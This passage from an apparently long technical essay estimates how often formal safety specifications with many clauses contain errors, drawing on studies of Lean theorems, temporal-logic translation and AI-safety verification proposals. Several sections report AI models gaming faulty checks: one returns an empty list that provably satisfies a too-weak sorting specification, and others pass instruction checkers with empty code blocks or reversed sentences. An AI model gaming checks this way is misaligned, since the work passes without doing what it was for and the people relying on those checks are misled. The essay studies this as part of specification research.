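| Clause 3 reads G not running | Contradicts clause 4 | Nothing is allowed |

Leaving G out of clause 1 makes it apply only at the first moment, but this is harmless because clauses 2 and 3 still forbid everything the faulty clause lets in. The same mistake in clause 3 changes what the specification allows. In general, a wrong clause is harmless only if the other clauses already forbid every behavior that it wrongly allows or wrongly forbids.

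The last two rows are the extreme cases. A clause that is true of every behaviour has no effect, while one that contradicts another clause leaves no allowed behaviour, even if the remaining clauses are correct. A single mistake can also make a clause both too weak and too strict. If the author types "empty" instead of "open" in clause 1, the clause forbids running with an empty reservoir and no longer forbids running with an open door.

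### What a program can check

A *satisfiability check* searches for at least one behaviour that meets the whole specification, so it would find the contradiction in the last row. Running the same check on the negation of a single clause shows whether any behaviour could violate that clause, and none can violate G (open → open). This second check has to be run on each clause separately, because the specification as a whole still rules out many behaviours.

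*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on 43 software projects with 2,705 formal specifications, all of which people had reviewed. Agents could submit a machine-checked proof that a specification was impossible to satisfy or that the reference program was wrong. While the test was being prepared, these proofs exposed several errors that the reviewers had missed.

But the contradiction in the pump example is visible only because of clause 4. Without that clause, a pump that never runs would satisfy the whole specification. A specification that contains only prohibitions will usually pass a satisfiability check, even if it forbids the system from doing its job.

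*Vacuity checks* detect parts of a specification that make no difference. In *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity*, Fisman, Kupferman and colleagues give an example with two clauses. One requires a grant to follow eventually whenever a system is busy, and the other requires the same whenever it is not busy. Together they require only that grants keep coming. The word "busy" has no effect, which suggests that the author meant something else. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) describes a simpler version that detects redundant clauses, which the other clauses already imply.

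In the pump example, this redundancy check would flag clause 2 if it read G (open → open). It would also flag clause 1 in the correct specification, because the other clauses imply it. If the author then left G out of clause 3, they would no longer imply clause 1, and the warning would disappear even though the specification was now wrong.

Neither kind of check reliably finds a clause that is only somewhat too weak or too strict. Such a clause is consistent with the others and has an effect, so only a comparison with what the author meant can show that it is wrong. One option is to prove the specification equivalent to a trusted one. CLEVER, a collection of 161 programming problems with human-written specifications, grades AI-written specifications this way. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) point out a gap in this method in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*. Two specifications that each contradict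 themselves count as equivalent, whatever their authors meant, because both allow nothing.

### Missing clauses

Suppose the specification has no clause requiring the pump to stop when there is air in the line. Even if every written clause were perfect, the pump could meet the specification while injecting air into a patient. A clause that is true of every behaviour has the same effect, but it is one of the n elements, and a satisfiability check can find it. The compounding formula leaves out missing clauses because they are not among the n elements.

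Omissions compound too. If a complete specification needs 300 requirements and the author has an independent 1% chance of forgetting each one, 95% of such specifications will lack at least one. That 1% is hard to measure without a complete list of what the author should have written.

Spreadsheet auditors face the same limit. Powell and colleagues knew in advance that they could not find errors in how a developer had formulated the problem, although these may be the most consequential errors. For specifications, Fisman and colleagues mention analyses that measure how fully a specification determines each of a system's signals. These can reveal gaps, but good specifications leave some choices open on purpose, so a person has to decide which gaps are mistakes.

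### Counting only the errors that matter

Call an error *consequential* if it changes what the whole artifact outputs or allows, and let q be the share of errors that are consequential. Each element then has a probability pq of containing a consequential error, and the formula becomes:

probability of at least one consequential error = 1 − (1 − pq)^n

If a quarter of errors are consequential, the running example (300 clauses with a 2% error rate) has 6 expected errors, of which 1.5 are consequential. The chance of at least one error of any kind is 99.8%, while the chance of at least one consequential error is about 78%. The table gives other values for the same example.

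| Share of errors that are consequential (q) | Expected consequential errors | Chance of at least one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 6 | 99.8% |
| 60% | 3.6 | 97% |
| 25% | 1.5 | 78% |
| 17% | 1 | 64% |
| 10% | 0.6 | 45% |
| 1% | 0.06 | 6% |

The 60% and 17% are the shares from the spreadsheet audit, and the 25% is only an illustration. Spreadsheets may also be a poor guide to specifications. Powell and colleagues suggest that most errors left in spreadsheets are unimportant because developers look out for errors in their key outputs and correct them. In a specification, people are more likely to notice a clause that is too strict, because a correct system fails verification against it and somebody investigates. A clause that is too weak causes no such failure, because a correct system satisfies it. Sosso and colleagues found that the human-written specifications in CLEVER tend to be too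 permissive, and this may be one reason why.

Replacing p with pq also assumes that whether one error is consequential does not depend on the others. The pump example violates this assumption. Leaving G out of clause 1 alone is harmless, and leaving it out of clause 3 alone lets a locked pump run, but only with its door closed. If G is missing from both, the pump may run with its door open at any time after the first moment. An author who thinks "always" is implied would make both mistakes, so a common cause can turn harmless errors into harmful ones.

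### When the system searches for the best allowed behaviour

A clause that is too weak allows extra behaviours, but these do harm only if the system carries them out. When q is used to predict harm, it therefore depends on which allowed behaviours the system carries out, as well as on the text of the specification.

Suppose an error in the specification wrongly allows one in a thousand of the plans that a system might consider. A system that picks a plan at random will pick a bad one 0.1% of the time. A system that generates a thousand independent plans has a 63% chance of including at least one bad plan, by the same compounding formula, and will choose a bad plan if it scores best. Bad plans may often score well, because people usually prohibit things that would otherwise be convenient. For example, a pump that keeps running while a nurse opens the door delivers its drug sooner than one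 that stops.

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, give a real example from CLEVER. They asked language models to write programs together with proofs that the programs met a given specification. One specification was supposed to require a program that sorts a list of numbers and removes duplicates. It had two clauses:

- A number is in the output exactly when it is in the input and appears once in the output.
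- The output is in ascending order.

The first clause is too weak. If the program leaves a number out, that number is not in the output and does not appear there once, so the clause is still true. One model returned an empty list for every input and proved that this met the specification. The second clause was correct but did not rule this out, because an empty list is in order.

For an input with six different numbers, the two clauses allow 64 outputs, one for each way of choosing which numbers to keep, and only one is right. A programmer trying to sort the list would produce the right one and might never notice the error in the specification. The models had several attempts, with error messages, to produce any program they could prove correct, and returning the empty list makes the proof easy.

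The same thing can happen in *synthesis*, where a tool automatically builds a system from its specification. Clause 4 of the pump specification says that the pump runs sooner or later, but no pump can guarantee this if a nurse leaves the door open forever. The author would have to add an assumption, such as "if someone closes the door sooner or later, the pump runs sooner or later". A pump that jams its own door open satisfies the new clause without ever running. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014) describes this general problem, in which a system meets its specification by forcing its surroundings to violate the assumptions. *On Well-Separation of GR(1) Specifications* presents a way to detect specifications that allow it. Omissions are dangerous here too, because the tool works only from the text. *Synthesizing Non Vacuous Systems* notes that an incomplete specification can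 lead to a system different from the one its designer intended.

Vasileva found similar loopholes in the programs that checked whether language models had followed instructions. One instruction asked for blocks of code, but its checker accepted empty blocks, which appeared in 82.4% of the responses that passed. The share ranged from 50.7% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet to 100% for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. Another instruction required a symmetrical pattern of sentence lengths, and 19.4% of passing responses achieved it by copying sentences in reverse. Llama 3.1 405B did this in 83.3% of its passes, more than ten times the rate of any Claude model, none of which exceeded 8%.

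Two other loopholes made little difference. In ten cases, models used character codes to disguise repeated words and get past a rule against repetition. In six cases, they satisfied two supposedly contradictory rules about the order of sentence lengths by writing only two sentences.

Vasileva interprets the loopholes as shortcuts that models take when they have many instructions. Some might have a simpler explanation, since an empty block is the easiest way to add a code block to an essay about renewable energy. Either way, the responses passed without doing what the instruction was for. The 82.4% is how often models exploited one faulty check, so it doesn't estimate q, which is the share of all faulty checks that matter, including any whose faults no model exploited.

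An error in a specification can also matter because it matches a fault in the system. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) tested how language models write specifications for programs that are wrong. When a specification let a wrong program pass, it was more often because the model had copied the program's mistake than because the specification was too weak. For GPT-5.4-mini, the counts were 17 against 12 on one set of programs and 21 against 13 on another. An author who writes clauses by looking at an existing system also risks copying its faults.

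### Does redundancy make most errors harmless?

The clauses of a large specification can overlap, so one might argue that the others usually make up for a wrong one. In *Inherent Vacuity for GR(1) Specifications*, Maoz and Shalom (2020) examined published specifications in a form of temporal logic designed for synthesis and found that parts with no effect were common. Weakening a redundant clause does no harm.

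But redundancy protects only against clauses that are too weak. Adding a clause to an intersection can remove behaviours but never restore them, so a correct clause cannot undo one that is too strict. Suppose an author gives each of the 300 clauses an independently written backup meant to express the same requirement. If every error makes a clause too weak, a requirement fails only when both versions are wrong, which has a 0.04% chance of happening. The chance of at least one failure among the 300 requirements is then at most 11%. If half of the errors instead make clauses too strict, each of the 600 clauses has a 1% chance of being too strict, and the overall chance of a consequential error stays at 99.8%.

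The 11% might still be acceptable to someone who worries only about a system doing what it should not, but it assumes that the two versions fail independently. If, when one version is wrong, the other is also wrong one time in ten, the probability that both are wrong rises to 0.2% and the chance of at least one such failure rises to 45%.

Engineers also have reasons to remove redundancy. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* recommends avoiding it because it adds work to testing and verification, and Maoz and Shalom found that deleting parts with no effect can make synthesis much faster. Removing redundancy leaves fewer clauses to get wrong, but it also removes clauses that might have compensated for an error elsewhere.

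The best evidence for the objection comes from *MutDafny* (2025), which tested specifications written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The researchers made small changes to programs and checked whether the specifications still accepted them. On average, the specifications rejected 82% of the changed programs. Of the 284 accepted programs that the researchers examined, 157 did exactly what the original did, 77 revealed weaknesses in the specification and 50 were unclear.

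That experiment changed the programs, but measuring q would require changing the clauses. Someone could introduce one realistic mistake at a time into a correct specification and check whether the set of allowed behaviours changes. Tools for this exist, since Fisman and colleagues show that comparing a specification with an altered version is no harder, in the worst case, than checking satisfiability. In the running example, redundancy would have to make at least 88% of mistakes harmless to bring the chance of a consequential error below 50%, and more than 99% to bring it below 5%.

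## What error rate per clause is realistic?

The 2% in the running example comes from code and spreadsheets, where people get roughly 1 to 5% of lines or distinct formulas wrong, so it is only a starting value for clauses. The rate for clauses may be higher because errors are harder to notice. A programmer can run a wrong line of code, and an accountant may notice an absurd total, but a clause that is too weak causes no visible failure. Most people also find temporal operators less familiar than sums and loops. The rate may be lower because a clause can be short and its author may spend an hour on it.

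Researchers have measured error rates from about 1% to 70% in formal statements, mostly in mathematics and programming. The rate depends mainly on who wrote the statements, what the researchers counted as an error, and whether anyone had reviewed the statements first.

### Fifty theorems, written and reviewed by experts

Lean is a language for writing mathematics so that a computer can check the proofs. The computer checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement expresses what the mathematician meant. So a theorem in Lean can be a misformalisation, just as a clause can.

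For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) wrote Lean statements of the main results of 50 papers from one of the top journals in pure mathematics. The team, which included mathematicians with experience of Lean, worked by hand for ten months. Wherever possible they used definitions from Lean's shared library, which other mathematicians had already reviewed. After writing each statement, they checked it in depth for missing assumptions, wrong edge cases and differences from the paper. When a paper was unclear, they asked its authors.

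The team then had AI models audit every file, first Claude Fable 5, then GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, then Claude Fable 5 again. The prompt asked for subtle errors in the statements and their underlying definitions, and suggested testing special cases. The team checked the findings. For 32 papers, the models found nothing of mathematical significance. For 11, they found mistakes the team had made. For the other 7, the published theorem was false because it lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one. One of these theorems bounds a positive quantity by a multiple of log ℓ, so it fails when ℓ is 1 and log ℓ is 0.

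Of the 50 statements, 22% were wrong after experts had written and reviewed them. With so few statements, the 95% interval is about 13% to 35%. Including slips in the papers themselves, the team had to correct 18 of the 50, or 36%. A specification can likewise inherit errors from the plain-language requirements behind its clauses.

The sample favours easy statements. The team rated 207 papers from 1 to 5 by how hard their main theorems would be to state in Lean. Of the 50 they formalised, 36 were rated 1, the easiest, and none were rated 4 or 5. Harder statements would probably have contained more mistakes.

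The AI audits seem to have caught most of the errors. By 2 October 2026, AI systems had proved 40 of the corrected statements, so those 40 are not false. Nobody had found another misformalisation by then, but a proved statement can still be too weak.

A theorem statement usually contains more than a clause does. It may have several assumptions, a definition or two and a conclusion, and a mistake in any of them makes the statement wrong. If a statement has m such parts, each with an independent error rate p, the probability that it is wrong is 1 − (1 − p)^m. Setting this equal to 0.22 gives p = 1 − 0.78^(1/m).

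| Parts per theorem statement | Error rate per part | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 22% | 13% to 35% |
| 3 | 7.9% | 4.5% to 13% |
| 5 | 4.8% | 2.7% to 8.3% |
| 10 | 2.5% | 1.4% to 4.2% |

Browning and colleagues did not count the parts in each statement, but five to ten seems a reasonable guess for a research theorem. That gives an error rate of 2.5 to 5% per part. If errors tend to occur together in the same statement, the true rate per part is higher, because the same number of errors makes fewer statements wrong.

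### What counts as an error?

FormalConjectures is a public collection of Lean statements, mainly of open mathematical problems. According to Browning and colleagues, it held 3,604 statements in October 2026, and its maintainers had merged 511 fixes for misformalisations, or about 14 per 100 statements. This is not quite an error rate, because a fix can correct several statements or be one of several to the same statement, and the count leaves out errors that nobody has noticed. Errors may also survive longer in open problems, because nobody has a proof to test the statement against.

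For miniF2F, a collection of 488 mathematics problems used to test AI theorem provers, the error rate depends heavily on what counts as an error. In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) compared every formal statement with its English version and found 16 that were impossible to prove, 81 that were "excessively simplified", meaning that the goal had changed significantly, and 88 that were simplified less severely. If these groups do not overlap, the error rate is 3% counting only the unprovable statements, 20% with the excessively simplified ones added, and 38% with all three groups. They corrected more than 300 Lean statements in total, so a stricter definition could give a higher rate.

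Some of these mistakes are clearer than others. One statement was unprovable because it was missing a pair of brackets. Another added three assumptions that certain expressions were not zero, which made the proof easier but were not in the original problem. An extra assumption weakens a theorem in the same way that an extra condition weakens a clause. For example, the infusion pump's alarm clause would be too weak if it applied only while the pump was running, but a reviewer might well pass it.

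The narrowest definition of an error counts only defects that a program can prove. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) ran automatic checks on five collections of Lean problems, looking for counterexamples, contradictory assumptions and traps in the language. For instance, Lean evaluates 2 − 3 as 0 for natural numbers, and any number divided by zero as 0. The checks proved 141 defects in FormalMath's 5,560 statements (2.5%) and 5 in ProofNet's 371 (1.3%). The percentages of faulty statements are slightly lower if some statements had more than one defect. The full error rates must be higher, because no program can prove that a true, consistent statement differs from what its author meant.

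Checking by hand doesn't remove all such defects. Ospanov and colleagues had reviewed every statement in their corrected miniF2F and written a proof for each, yet the programs still reported 8 proven defects in each of its two versions. A statement with contradictory assumptions can still be proved, because anything follows from a contradiction. But a proven statement shouldn't have a counterexample, and 3 of the 8 defects in each version were counterexamples, perhaps because the two teams used slightly different files.

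The measured error rate depends as much on how thorough the check is as on how an error is defined. *CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) presents its benchmark as high-quality, curated and free of specifications with vacuous solutions. Automatic testing by another group later flagged 18 of its 161 specifications (11%). Sosso and colleagues had AI agents write their own specifications and compare them with the originals, and the agents found errors in 80 (50%). Thakur, Lee and colleagues reviewed and accepted all 80 findings.

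Of those 80 faulty specifications, 48 had slips in writing Lean rather than errors about what the program should do. In 15, the author had written "and" where the meaning required "if … then". The same slip in the pump's alarm clause would give G (empty and F alarm), which requires the reservoir to be empty at every moment. Another 12 had operators that grouped the wrong way. The most common of the remaining errors was misreading the English description.

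### Rates for temporal logic

A clause in the pump specification is closer to a single temporal-logic formula than to a theorem. The table gives error rates for translating English requirements into such formulas, before anyone reviewed the translations. The rates come from Greenman and colleagues; Newcomb and Ochoa's *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026); and Ma, Wen and colleagues' *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025).

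| Who or what wrote the formulas | Number of formulas | Share wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Students, written survey | 285 | 47% |
| Students, interviews | 55 | 47% |
| Researchers | 58 | 28% |
| Six language models, requirements from industry and universities | 450 | about 25% |
| GPT-4o, aerospace requirements | 112 | 56% |
| Language model combined with fixed translation rules, aerospace requirements | 112 | 12% |

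The human error rates are probably too high for ordinary clauses. Greenman and colleagues chose many of their questions because earlier students' answers had revealed misconceptions. In the written survey, 18 of the student answers marked wrong were correct on another reasonable reading of the English. The students could check the grammar of their formulas but were not allowed to test what the formulas meant. The researchers were unpaid volunteers who answered only two of these questions each, so they had little reason to double-check.

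Still, all 29 researchers had used or studied temporal logic before, and 22 worked at least partly in formal methods. The formulas were also simple, describing a panel with three coloured lights. Experts who get a quarter of such formulas wrong on a first attempt are unlikely to get only 2% wrong in the first draft of a specification for a medical device. A colleague who reads the formulas would not catch every error either. When Greenman and colleagues asked people to translate formulas into English, 15% of the researchers' answers were wrong, as were 23 to 24% of the students'.

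Much more data exist for novices. Jovanovic and Sullivan (2024), in *Right or Wrong*, analysed 93,283 answers submitted to a teaching website by people learning Alloy, a language for modelling software designs. Of the 6,269 answers that used temporal logic, 1,513 were correct, 1,162 did not compile and 3,594 compiled but were wrong, so 70% of the answers that compiled were wrong. About half of these wrong answers were both too weak and too strict, 1,015 were only too weak and 748 were only too strict.

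The 70% overstates how often novices fail, because it counts every wrong submission from someone who keeps retrying the same exercise. Counting each person's tries at an exercise as one series is fairer. In one set of temporal-logic exercises, 41% of these series began with a correct answer and 81% eventually included one. In a harder set, the figures were 23% and 61%. The website helps by showing a case where the person's answer differs from a hidden correct formula. Someone writing a real specification has no correct formula to compare with, though a professional is less likely to give up after a few tries.

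### Language models and real requirements

Newcomb and Ochoa took 15 requirements from seven real specification documents and had six models translate each requirement into a formula five times. The models included GPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. The best model got 17% of its formulas wrong and the worst got 37% wrong. Some of these errors would be harmless in practice, since the count includes faults of style such as defining a term that the formula never uses.

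More than half of the errors came from three of the 15 requirements, while two others produced none. The hardest requirement allowed an operator to override a system manually except under two conditions. Models tended to write that if neither condition holds, override is permitted. This formula leaves out the point of the requirement, which was to forbid override when either condition holds. Four of the six models failed on it in all five attempts. An author who used one of these models for a long specification could expect the same mistake in every clause with an "except", and repeating the translation would rarely help.

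The aerospace requirements come closest to a safety specification. Ma and colleagues collected them from two real systems, and many contain nested conditions and exceptions. In one, a navigation system in a certain mode will set its output to one of four types of computation. GPT-4o left out the F ("eventually") operator, so its formula required the output to change immediately. A correct system that took a moment to set its output would have violated the formula.

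GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its 56% is weak evidence about current models. The 12% from Ma and colleagues is more informative. They had a language model break each requirement into a tree of conditions and simple facts, which a program then checked and translated by fixed rules. All the resulting formulas were grammatical, but about one in eight was still wrong.

### A low, a middle and a high value

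A team specifying an infusion pump has stronger reasons for care than people writing hundreds of benchmark problems, who lose little if one is wrong. But benchmark problems are easier to specify, because a theorem or programming exercise usually has a precise meaning and often a known solution to test against. Even so, besides the 80 CLEVER problems with errors, Sosso and colleagues found 13 whose descriptions allowed a valid reading different from the official one. Safety requirements, with words like "unless" and "promptly", leave more room for differing interpretations.

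The gap between the students' 47% and the researchers' 28% suggests that experience helps. None of these studies measured engineers who write temporal logic every day with good tools.

The values below apply to clauses that their writers consider finished, before any dedicated audit. They are judgments, so the low and high values are not the limits of a confidence interval.

| Value | Error rate per clause | When it would be plausible |
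| --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 0.5% | Short, clear requirements with examples to test each clause against |
| Middle | 5% | Experts write the clauses and other experts review them |
| High | 20% | Complicated or vague requirements, with little effective review |

The low value comes from specifications that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote for the problems in CLEVER. Sosso and colleagues had the model compare its 161 specifications with the official ones, and it judged 10 of its own to be wrong. After they gave it written guidance, examples and test cases, that fell to 2, or 1.2%. If a specification has two or three clauses, the error rate is about 0.5% per clause. This figure is optimistic because the model judged its own work, although the researchers inspected its verdicts. The problems are also adapted from a public 2021 set of exercises, which the model may have seen in training. But models have improved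 since Opus 4.6, and Panko also estimates 0.5% for simple actions such as typing, so it is not an absurd target for easy clauses.

The best evidence for the middle value is the 22% error rate that Browning and colleagues found after expert review. That is 4.8% per part if each theorem has five parts, or 2.5% if it has ten. The 14% from FormalConjectures would give 3% or 1.5% on the same assumptions. The temporal-logic studies suggest a higher rate. A review would have to remove more than four-fifths of the researchers' errors to bring 28% down to 5%, and people who misread 15% of formulas may not manage that. A middle value of 5% is a compromise between these two kinds of evidence.

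The high value is roughly the rate found by treating each theorem statement as a single clause, and is a little below the first-draft rates for researchers and for the six language models. Rates of 50% or more have come from students, older models and the specifications in CLEVER, where each specification covers a whole program. Those rates seem too high for single clauses written by professionals.

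The 2% in the running example therefore lies between the low and middle values. It is reasonable for a careful team with clear requirements, but for a typical specification it is more likely too low than too high.

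## What does the model predict for a safety specification with hundreds of clauses?

Some published safety specifications are much shorter than 300 clauses, partly because they leave so much out. *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues) translates nine German motorway rules into formulas that a self-driving car can check. The formulas use 33 separately defined terms, such as "in congestion" and "keeps safe distance". At a 2% error rate, nine formulas have a 17% chance of containing an error. Including the definitions brings the total to 42 elements and the chance to 57%. "In congestion" appears in three of the nine rules, so an error in its definition could make all three rules wrong.

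One of the nine looks too strict as printed. The rule is that the car must not move into the right-hand lane if a vehicle ahead is about to join from a ramp, but the formula uses F ("now or later") with no time limit. Read literally, it forbids a car in the middle lane with a merging vehicle ahead from entering the right-hand lane at any later time. This may never matter in a short recording, but on a long journey it would keep the car away from most exits.

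A second set of rules, in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* by Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, covers intersections without pedestrians, cyclists, buses or police signals. Even these rules need a table of 16 road signs with 56 numbers to determine who has right of way, and any of those numbers could be wrong. A later list of the same signs has 103 where the table has 102, apparently a typo. A specification for driving through a real city could easily need hundreds of clauses.

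Software specifications are often longer. The 43 projects that Ye and colleagues used to test AI agents average 63 formal specifications each, and each specification is a separate requirement, like a clause. A project that validates security certificates has 119, and the largest project has 203. So 50 clauses is ordinary for a modest software project, 300 is more than any of the 43 has, and a system with several such components could reach 1,000.

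### What proposals for safe AI ask of a specification

The best-known proposal to rely on such specifications is Guaranteed Safe AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes its three parts: a world model that predicts the effects of an AI system's actions, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

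"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks safety specifications from level 0, no specification, to level 7, which would encode everything humans might want in every context. Some of its near-term examples need only a few clauses, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. At level 6, people write comprehensive safety properties by hand. Compounding is therefore a bigger problem for the more ambitious versions of the proposal, which need more clauses.

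Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a specification "may need to be highly accurate", especially if the AI system is good at planning, because such a system may find the cases where the specification and its authors' intentions differ. They also use the compounding formula themselves, but for the world model. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each of n steps, a plan proved safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. At 0.1% per step, that is 37% for 1,000 steps. (If errors are not independent, ε has to be the limit at each step given that the earlier steps were right.)

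A "rulebook" for self-driving cars ranks rules by priority instead of requiring the car to satisfy all of them. If two rules conflict, the car can follow the higher-ranked one, so a single contradiction need not rule out every action, though the ranking itself could also be wrong.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme based on these ideas. Its original thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), said that teams of humans must audit the mathematical models behind any guarantee. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that the programme then dropped its plan to train specialised AI and expanded its work on general tools for mathematical assurance because ordinary frontier models were improving faster than expected. The revised thesis, also titled *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, May 2026), says that as proof becomes easier to scale, "the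 trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". The programme therefore wants tools that show human auditors edge cases and counterexamples.

People who build verified software with AI report the same shift. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) says the largest remaining risk is a specification that doesn't match its published standard. Such a mismatch caused a defect in the project's code for FrodoKEM, a method of exchanging encryption keys. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), independent reviewers used concrete counterexamples to find specification faults that the AI agents' own tests had missed. *Specifications for Humans, Agents, and Tooling* (2026) adds that the specifications needed are already large and complex enough to strain existing verification tools.

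Critics mostly doubt that anyone can write the important clauses. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world, and that terms like "harm" and "misinformation" resist exact definition. For example, a genuine photograph can mislead when shown out of context. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where the proposal was drafted, calls it "risible" to claim that people will be able to specify and verify non-trivial safety properties.

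Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies to such objections. A specification can rule out dangerous states in one narrow setting without describing everything people value. It can be narrower still if a simple backup controller is available, because the verifier then only has to show that the main system stays in states from which the backup can recover. AI can look for gaps and inconsistencies, and people can read and criticise an explicit specification. The first two suggestions reduce n in the formula, and the others reduce p. None of them fully answers Dickson's concern about clauses that nobody knows how to write, which the formula does not count.

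### Expected errors at three error rates

The table applies the low, middle and high error rates from the previous section to specifications of three lengths. The last column assumes that each wrong idea makes ten clauses wrong, as in the earlier example.

| Error rate per clause | Clauses | Expected wrong clauses | Chance of at least one if errors are independent | Chance of at least one if errors come in tens |
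| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | 50 | 0.25 | 22% | 2.5% |
| 0.5% | 300 | 1.5 | 78% | 14% |
| 0.5% | 1,000 | 5 | 99.3% | 39% |
| 5% | 50 | 2.5 | 92% | 23% |
| 5% | 300 | 15 | over 99.9% | 79% |
| 5% | 1,000 | 50 | over 99.9% | 99.4% |
| 20% | 50 | 10 | over 99.9% | 67% |
| 20% | 300 | 60 | over 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 20% | 1,000 | 200 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

At the middle error rate, the model predicts an average of 15 errors in a 300-clause specification. If errors are independent, about one such specification in five million has no errors, but if errors occur in groups of ten, about one in five has none.

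Grouping has little effect on the chance of at least one error once several whole groups are likely to be wrong. The error rate per clause must be at least 45% for 50 clauses, 9.5% for 300 and 3% for 1,000 to keep that chance above 95% when errors come in groups of ten. At the middle rate of 5%, grouping therefore lowers the chance considerably for 300 clauses but hardly at all for 1,000.

Differences between authors' error rates can matter however long the specification is. With a 2% average rate and a correlation of 0.1 between clauses, the chance of at least one error is 48% for 300 clauses and only 58% for 1,000, because many authors in that model make almost no mistakes. The differences stop mattering only when the specification is so long that even careful authors can expect several errors.

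### Changing one assumption at a time

The next table starts from the running example of 300 clauses with a 2% error rate per clause and changes one assumption in each row, except the last row, which changes all three. The rows that assume a quarter of errors are consequential include only those errors.

| Change | Expected errors | Chance of at least one | Chance of none |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
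| None | 6 | 99.8% | 0.2% |
| Errors come in groups of ten | 6 | 45% | 55% |
| Two-thirds of authors have a 0.5% rate, one-third 5% | 6 | 85% | 15% |
| A quarter of errors are consequential | 1.5 | 78% | 22% |
| All three changes | 1.5 | 13% | 87% |

The calculation for the last row treats each type of author separately. A careful author has a 0.5% chance of getting each of the 30 ideas wrong, and a quarter of wrong ideas have consequences, so the risk of a consequential error is 0.125% per idea. For a careless author, it is 1.25%.

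- Careful author, no consequential errors: 0.99875^30 = 96.3%
- Careless author, no consequential errors: 0.9875^30 = 68.6%
- All authors: 2/3 × 96.3% + 1/3 × 68.6% = 87.1%

The chance of a flawless specification rises from one in 430 to 55% when only the grouping changes, and the chance of one without consequential errors reaches 87% when everything changes. The expected number of errors changes much less, falling from 6 to no lower than 1.5. The model is therefore far more reliable for estimating how much repair work to budget for than for judging whether a specification is perfect.

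The 13% is also sensitive to the model's assumptions. It assumes that a wrong idea is harmful in all ten of its clauses or in none. If each clause instead has its own one-in-four chance of being consequential, the figure rises to 34%. If half of the risk comes from slips in single clauses, as in the mixed case considered earlier, it is 42%. If both types of author make errors two and a half times as often, which raises the average to the middle rate of 5%, the 13% becomes 26%.

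### How errors clustered in 2,705 real specifications

AI agents found errors in 38 of Ye and colleagues' 2,705 reviewed specifications (1.4%), which allows a rare check on these assumptions. If the errors had been independent and the 43 projects equal in size, about 25 projects would have contained at least one defective specification, but only nine did.

Differences in project size cannot explain this. Even in the most extreme case, where 13 projects have the maximum of 203 specifications each and the rest have almost none, we would expect about 12 projects to contain errors if errors were independent.

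Common causes explain at least part of it. One project had 16 of the 38 defects, all classed as mistranslated definitions or semantics. Another, which handles bit strings, had seven defects with two causes. Three specifications did not require two strings to have the same length, and four did not account for the limit on how large a number the computer can store. In a third project, three specifications omitted the requirement that the function for comparing two keys behave consistently.

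If the projects were equal in size, this much clustering would correspond to a correlation of about 0.12 between specifications in the same project. The running example would then have a little over a 40% chance of containing an error, which is close to the figure in the row for groups of ten and far below 99.8%.

However, the agents could report an error only when they could formally refute the clause, so a clause that was merely too weak would usually pass. The 1.4% is therefore a minimum, and some of the 34 apparently clean projects may contain clauses that are weaker than intended. If the missed errors are spread more evenly across projects than the reported ones, the true correlation is lower than 0.12.

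### After a search that finds nothing

The 99.8% probability of at least one error applies to unchecked 300-clause specifications with a 2% error rate per clause. Once a reviewer has searched a specification and found no errors, it should be compared with other specifications that would pass the same search.

Suppose the reviewer has an independent 80% chance of noticing each error. This is about how well the two AI auditors did in the study by Ye and colleagues. Claude Opus 4.8 found 25 of the 30 defects that OpenAI's Codex found, and Codex found 25 of Claude's 33. (Both may have found the easy ones, which would make 80% too high.)

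A clause passes the search if it is right (a 98% chance) or if it is wrong and the reviewer misses the error (2% × 20% = 0.4%). By Bayes' rule, a clause that has passed is right with probability 0.98/0.984, or 99.6%. If all 300 clauses pass, the chance that they are all right is (0.98/0.984)^300, or 29%. A search that finds no errors therefore lowers the chance of an error from 99.8% to 71%, and the expected number of errors from 6 to 1.2.

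If authors differ in how careful they are, passing the same search is more reassuring. A specification by a careless author, with a 5% error rate, would pass about five times in a million, while one by a careful author would pass 30% of the time. A specification that passes therefore almost certainly has a careful author, and the chance that it contains an error falls from 85% to 26%.

| Share of errors the reviewer would notice | Chance of an error after a clean search, every author at 2% | Chance of an error after a clean search, careful and careless authors |
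| --- | --- | --- |
| No search | 99.8% | 85% |
| 50% | 95% | 53% |
| 80% | 71% | 26% |
| 95% | 26% | 7% |

If every author had a 2% error rate per clause, a search that catches 80% of errors would find none only 0.8% of the time. Finding none therefore suggests that the author is better than average or that the search was less effective than it seemed. For instance, a reviewer who shares the author's misconception about an operator could read every clause without noticing the errors it caused.

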